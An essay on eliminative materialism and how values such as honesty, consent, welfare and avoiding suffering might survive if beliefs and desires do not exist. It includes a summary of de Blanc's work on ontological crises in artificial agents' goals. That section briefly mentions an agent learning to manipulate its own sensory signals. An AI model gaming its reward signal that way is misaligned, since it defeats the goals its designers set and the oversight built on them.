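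Our need to talk about beliefs shows how much we would lose by stopping, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs exist. Navigators who steer by the stars would find it very hard to manage without treating them as points on a huge sphere around the earth, even though no such sphere exists.

### Object, measure and valuing

Some values are partly about beliefs and desires. People don't want others to deceive them. They also think a surgeon should operate only if the patient consents, which normally involves understanding what the surgeon will do and intending to allow it.

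If there are no beliefs or intentions, nobody has ever broken a rule against causing false beliefs, because there have never been any to cause. But every surgeon has broken the rule requiring consent, since no patient has ever consented. Hardly anyone would accept either conclusion, which suggests that people care about something these rules do not fully capture.

Other values use desires as a measure. On one theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In a simple version, her welfare is

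*W* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the strength of her desire *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the desire is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Suppose Anna wants to keep her flat, with strength 10, and wants a quiet evening, with strength 3. If she has a quiet evening but the landlord evicts her, her welfare is 3 instead of 13. If she has no desires, there is nothing to add up, and her welfare is 0 whatever happens. The same is true of everyone else, so the theory can no longer say that any outcome is better than any other.

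Economists could measure what people choose instead of what they want. But if Carruthers is right about habits, a man who goes to get the nail scissors and starts brushing his teeth instead would then count as getting what is good for him. Although Carruthers thinks desires exist, his account of them would also cast doubt on the theory that satisfying people's desires makes them better off, because on his account a desire can misrepresent how valuable something is.

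Finally, valuing something may consist in having a belief or a desire. To value an ancient forest, for example, may be to want it to survive, or to believe that its survival would be good. If so, and if eliminativists are right, nobody values anything, including things that have nothing to do with minds. This result may make the least practical difference, although it sounds like the worst. People who now chain themselves to trees would still do so. As with assertion, an eliminativist would have to find another way to describe what these people are doing.

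Paul and Patricia Churchland expect neuroscience to help with that description. In a book discussed in Undark's *On Neuroscience and Morality*, Patricia Churchland argues that we need neuroscience and evolution to understand how people make moral decisions. Paul Churchland (1998), in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, tried to explain moral thinking with neural networks, which researchers had first used to model simpler abilities such as recognising things and controlling movement. In the 2009 version, he hopes that neurobiology and moral theory will inform each other and expects the greatest effect on metaethics, in which he includes the study of how people know what is right.

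Churchland argues elsewhere that moral knowledge resembles the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master. He doubts that it consists of stored rules, because no creature could find the relevant rule among so many and apply it in time.

An account like this might explain, without mentioning beliefs, what it is to value honesty. But it doesn't explain what honesty is if nobody has ever had a false belief. A network could presumably learn from examples to sort honest remarks from dishonest ones, much as the small network learned to sort sentences about dogs and fish. We would still want to know what the dishonest remarks had in common, and why that was bad.

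### Whether the flatmate lied

Suppose that to be honest is to avoid causing false beliefs. Whether the flatmate was dishonest with Anna then depends on what becomes of beliefs. The answers below are inferences from positions in the debate, which are mostly about minds rather than honesty.

If people do turn out to have beliefs, then a man whom everyone called dishonest was dishonest for the reason they supposed. Psychologists might still teach him something about how to be honest, for example by showing which true remarks people tend to misunderstand.

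**Beliefs are revised.** Suppose that beliefs turn out to come only in degrees. Anna was 60 per cent confident that she had heard a visitor, and his lie lowered her confidence to 10 per cent. He has moved her 50 points away from the truth, so we can ask how dishonest he was as well as whether he was dishonest. If he had instead told her, truthfully, that the shutter had been banging all day, and her confidence had fallen to 30 per cent, this would also count against him, though less. So the revised value might be more demanding than the old one, which many people think they can satisfy by never saying anything untrue.

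**Beliefs are socially made.** On this view, he was still dishonest, just as forging banknotes is still wrong even though money is socially made. But the wrong may lie partly in what others now expect of Anna. She will tell the landlord that nobody knocked, and the landlord will hold her to it. Communities might also differ over what counts as giving someone a belief. In a market where nobody expects a seller's "final price" to be final, a seller who says it may not be doing so.

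If beliefs do not exist, a man who lies to Anna about who knocked does not give her a false belief, but he still does something to her. Before he spoke, she was about to ring the landlord, and afterwards she went back to her bath. If something in her still registers how things are and guides what she does, he interfered with it, and we could describe honesty as not interfering in this way. If Rosenberg is right and nothing in her brain is about anything, this description fails too, because no state of hers could be wrong about who knocked. We could then object only to the lie's consequences, such as the unpaid rent, and a lie that had no bad consequences would be hard to criticise.

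Theory-theory leaves all four outcomes open. The commonsense theory of beliefs and desires may be nearly right, need correction or be badly wrong. If people learn it from their culture, as Heyes thinks, they may also shape one another to fit it. If the theory is false but innate, Anna may still feel deceived after concluding that nobody has beliefs.

If people simulate one another, and Barker is right that simulators can't be badly wrong, beliefs are more likely to survive or need only revision. But people could still misdescribe the states they simulate, and they could shape one another's minds, so the other outcomes remain possible. Gordon's version of simulation theory gives honesty some extra protection, because we could often state what honesty requires, like his explanations of actions, in terms of facts instead of beliefs. For example, the flatmate should have told Anna that the landlord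 knocked, because the landlord did knock.

The view that people learn a practice of giving reasons fits best with the outcomes in which beliefs survive in Hutto's minimal sense or are socially made. People could also refine the practice, which would be a sort of revision. But the view doesn't exclude the last outcome, since people can learn a practice that presupposes something unreal, as witch trials presupposed witches.

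### Giving up the value or moving it

Someone who decides that beliefs do not exist could drop the values that mention them. Doctors once thought it important to keep the body's four humours in balance, and they dropped that aim when they stopped accepting that the humours existed. They lost little, because they had wanted the balance for the sake of health, which they could pursue in other ways.

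Honesty is partly like this. People who can rely on what others tell them find it easier to pay the rent on time and catch trains, and that would be true even if there were no beliefs. But many people also object to deception in itself, whatever its effects. Anna might resent the lie even if the landlord had only come to say that she owed nothing. If she gave up this value, she would have to regard her resentment as a mistake.

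Alternatively, she could carry the value over to whatever most resembles belief. Tümkaya's reading of eliminative materialism suits this approach. He argues that it is mainly a recommendation to re-engineer our concepts in light of successful science, and is not motivated by a wish to believe in as few things as possible. On this reading, honesty would change along with the concept of belief. But someone still has to decide which new concept should replace the old one in our values.

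### A corridor with one square too many

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a precise way to carry an artificial agent's goals over from one model of the world to another. Programmers can give such an agent a goal by assigning a number, called a utility, to each state that its model allows. The agent then tries to bring about states with high utility. If it later adopts a better model that lacks those states, its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent with a classical model of physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by how atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms are not basic or clearly defined, and the model might not include them at all.

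His worked example is much simpler. An agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four squares are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

To translate the goal, the agent needs a function φ that matches each square in the new corridor with squares in the old one. The match can be uncertain, so φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that new square *s* corresponds to old square *t*. The utility of a new square is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

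*U*₁(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*₀(*t*).

De Blanc chooses φ and a second function, which translates in the other direction, so that each model can be used to make the other's predictions. Suppose the agent takes a square in the new corridor, translates it into the old one, moves right there, and translates the result back. The outcome should match the new model's prediction for a move to the right as closely as possible. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match as closely as possible. De Blanc wrote a program that started with random numbers and gradually improved them, and he reports the best result from ten runs.

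| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The last row isn't in de Blanc's paper, but it follows from the same numbers and is harder to accept. Suppose the programmers chose square 2 because it has a window. The middle square of the new corridor either has the window or doesn't, so it should be worth 1 or 0. The figure of 0.503 measures how well the squares correspond when the agent moves and looks around, and it was calculated without using the programmers' reason for choosing square 2.

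The same difficulty would arise with honesty. Suppose we give a utility of −10 to Anna having a false belief about the visitor and 0 to her not having one. A new neuroscience describes three possible states for her, N1, N2 and N3. De Blanc's method matches N1 with having the false belief, N3 with not having it, and N2 equally with both, so their utilities are −10, −5 and 0. But whether N2 is half as bad as the false belief depends on why the false belief was bad. If it was bad because it led Anna to neglect the rent, and N2 makes her neglect it half as often, −5 may be about right. But if it was bad because she had a false picture of the world, and N2 isn't a picture of anything, N2 may not be bad at all.

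De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and large models would take far too much computing. He also assumes that the old and new models will resemble each other because both are models of the same reality. Eliminativists deny that the commonsense theory of mind will resemble the theory that replaces it. As he describes it, the method has no cut-off, so it uses the best match even when that match is poor. For example, it might turn the goal of pleasing Zeus into the goal of pleasing electrical discharges.

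De Blanc also mentions that the problem could be avoided by defining the agent's goal entirely by what it senses, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because we care about what happens in the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate its own signals. A rule against uttering false sentences has a similar weakness. It doesn't mention beliefs, so it might survive without them, provided that sentences can still be false. But the flatmate could obey it and still mislead Anna by telling her, truthfully, that the shutter has been loose for weeks.

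Others have extended the problem to people. Everyday thinking treats persons and their pains as basic parts of the world, although physics does not, and nobody has worked out which movements of particles are painful. In practice, people seem to avoid translating their values. They keep the everyday picture and turn to science only for particular questions. If neuroscientists rejected beliefs, people would probably do the same and go on calling the flatmate a liar. This works in familiar cases but gives little guidance in unfamiliar ones, such as deciding when a fetus begins to feel pain. There may also be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary moral rules.

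### Valuing something that does not exist

Another response is that learning that something is absent changes our beliefs but not our values. A man who waits all day for a letter and gets only bills still wants a letter. Likewise, someone who values true belief could still value it after discovering that nobody has beliefs, and she would conclude that the world is worse than she thought.

This makes sense for some ideals, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose engineers could build a creature with separate inner states that perfectly fitted the commonsense description of beliefs. Someone who valued true belief for its own sake would have a reason to want many such creatures, and perhaps to prefer them to her neighbours. But most people who care about honesty care about how they treat the neighbours they already have, so their value seems to be tied to those people, whatever their inner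 states are like.

The response also fails when the missing thing was supposed to make other things good. A believer who thinks kindness is good only because God commands it would have to find another reason to value kindness, or stop valuing it, if she lost her faith. People who think welfare consists only of satisfied desires face a similar problem, because if there are no desires, they cannot say that anyone's life is going well.

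The response faces a further difficulty if valuing is itself a propositional attitude. On this response, a person's beliefs change while her values stay the same. An eliminativist who accepts that description has accepted that there are beliefs, so she would need another way to describe what changes and what doesn't.

### Keeping honesty as a fiction

People could instead keep the value by treating beliefs as a useful fiction. Joyce points out that this could be good advice for some people and bad for others, depending on what they would lose by giving up talk of beliefs. He imagines a man called Paul who is happy to stop talking about beliefs while everyone around him keeps the fiction. When someone asks Paul whether he believes it will stop raining soon, he has no easy way to answer. If this happens often enough, he may do better to adopt the fiction too. Joyce adds that the fiction might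 be a temporary measure for people who no longer accept that beliefs exist but still habitually talk about them.

Within the fiction, the flatmate made Anna believe something false and so wronged her. But he could ask why he should care about a wrong that exists only in a fiction. Footballers accept penalties under invented rules because they have chosen to play, but nobody can choose to stop dealing with other people altogether. Anna would presumably have to answer by pointing to something outside the fiction, such as the advantages of being able to rely on what he tells her. The fiction would then be a convenient way of stating a value that doesn't depend on anyone having beliefs.

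### Courts and clinics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on folk psychology as a theory, revised in November 2025, now considers what the debate means for law. Most serious crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intention or recklessness. According to the entry, if eliminativists are right, lawyers may have to rethink such doctrines from first principles. They could try to base the law on a neuroscience that does without folk psychology, or make more use of legal fictions like the "reasonable person", an imaginary figure with whom courts compare defendants.

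The encyclopedia also describes a less drastic view, which Próchnicki defended in 2024. He thinks the law has developed everyday ideas about belief and intention into formal categories of its own. Lawyers, he argues, should keep testing and revising these categories in light of scientific findings, but should not let the findings displace them. They should also make sure that people can still understand the law and hold one another responsible. The encyclopedia leaves open how far the law may depart from everyday ideas, and whether the public must still be able to understand it when it does.

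Próchnicki's view suits a legal system in which beliefs survive, are revised or are socially made. If there are no intentions, usefulness alone is a poor reason to imprison someone for having one. But courts might be able to replace some of what they would lose. Suppose two drivers each kill a pedestrian. If they had seen the pedestrian, one would have braked and the other would have accelerated. The drivers differ in this way even if neither has any intentions, and this difference is probably much of what a court wants to know when it asks whether a death was an accident.

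Therapy may be less vulnerable than law, because a treatment can work even if the explanation for it is wrong. Sailors cured scurvy with lemons long before anyone knew about vitamins. Similarly, if a woman who was terrified of lifts can ride to the tenth floor after talking to a therapist, she will still be able to do so whatever neuroscientists discover. If eliminativism is true, the therapist's explanation of her recovery is wrong, and a better one might lead to better treatment. But Stich and Ravenscroft's view that eliminativism would make much of clinical psychology useless seems too strong.

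Clinicians may also have to change their approach for reasons unrelated to eliminativism. A 2025 review by Long, Catmur and Bird, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that no existing account based on a faulty theory of mind adequately explains how autistic people think. McGeer describes a mutual misunderstanding that Damian Milton calls the double empathy problem. A clinician who agrees with them has a reason to help both sides of a conversation rather than treat one as defective, and can do so without doubting that either side has beliefs.

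### Values about suffering

Many arguments against the existence of beliefs do not apply to sensations. A newborn baby can be in pain without having a thought we could express with a "that" clause, and the same may be true of a fish. So people who mainly care about preventing pain might think that eliminativism about beliefs and desires hardly affects their values.

Much suffering seems to involve propositional attitudes. Someone grieves because she believes that her friend is dead, and she dreads an operation because she expects it to hurt. Even physical pain may not be entirely separate from desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes patients who, after taking drugs such as morphine, say that they are in excruciating pain but that it isn't unpleasant. If they are right, we should presumably want to prevent the unpleasantness rather than the pain itself. Some philosophers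 might say that an unpleasant sensation is just one that the person wants to stop, in which case the value of preventing suffering still depends on desire. Others might say that unpleasantness is a feeling that can occur without any desire.

Some philosophers are eliminativists about pain or feeling too. In 1978 Daniel Dennett used the morphine cases to argue that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent. People think that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain and that pain is necessarily awful. Both ideas can't be true of the patients, so Dennett suggested that the concept may pick out nothing real. More recently, Keith Frankish has argued that experiences only seem to have the felt qualities we find when we introspect. John Searle replies to such views that, for consciousness, the appearance is the reality.

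If Dennett or Frankish is right, values about suffering face the same choices as honesty, but successors to them are easier to find. A man with a broken leg is in a state that makes him cry out, stops him sleeping and drives him to get help, whether or not our concept of pain is coherent. Doctors can keep trying to end that state, whatever philosophers decide to call it.

Values about suffering could not replace all the others, however. Suppose the landlord had only come to return an umbrella, which he left on the step, and Anna never finds out that her flatmate lied. Nobody suffers. Someone who still thinks the flatmate should have told her the truth cares about something besides suffering, and has to decide what that is if Anna has no beliefs.
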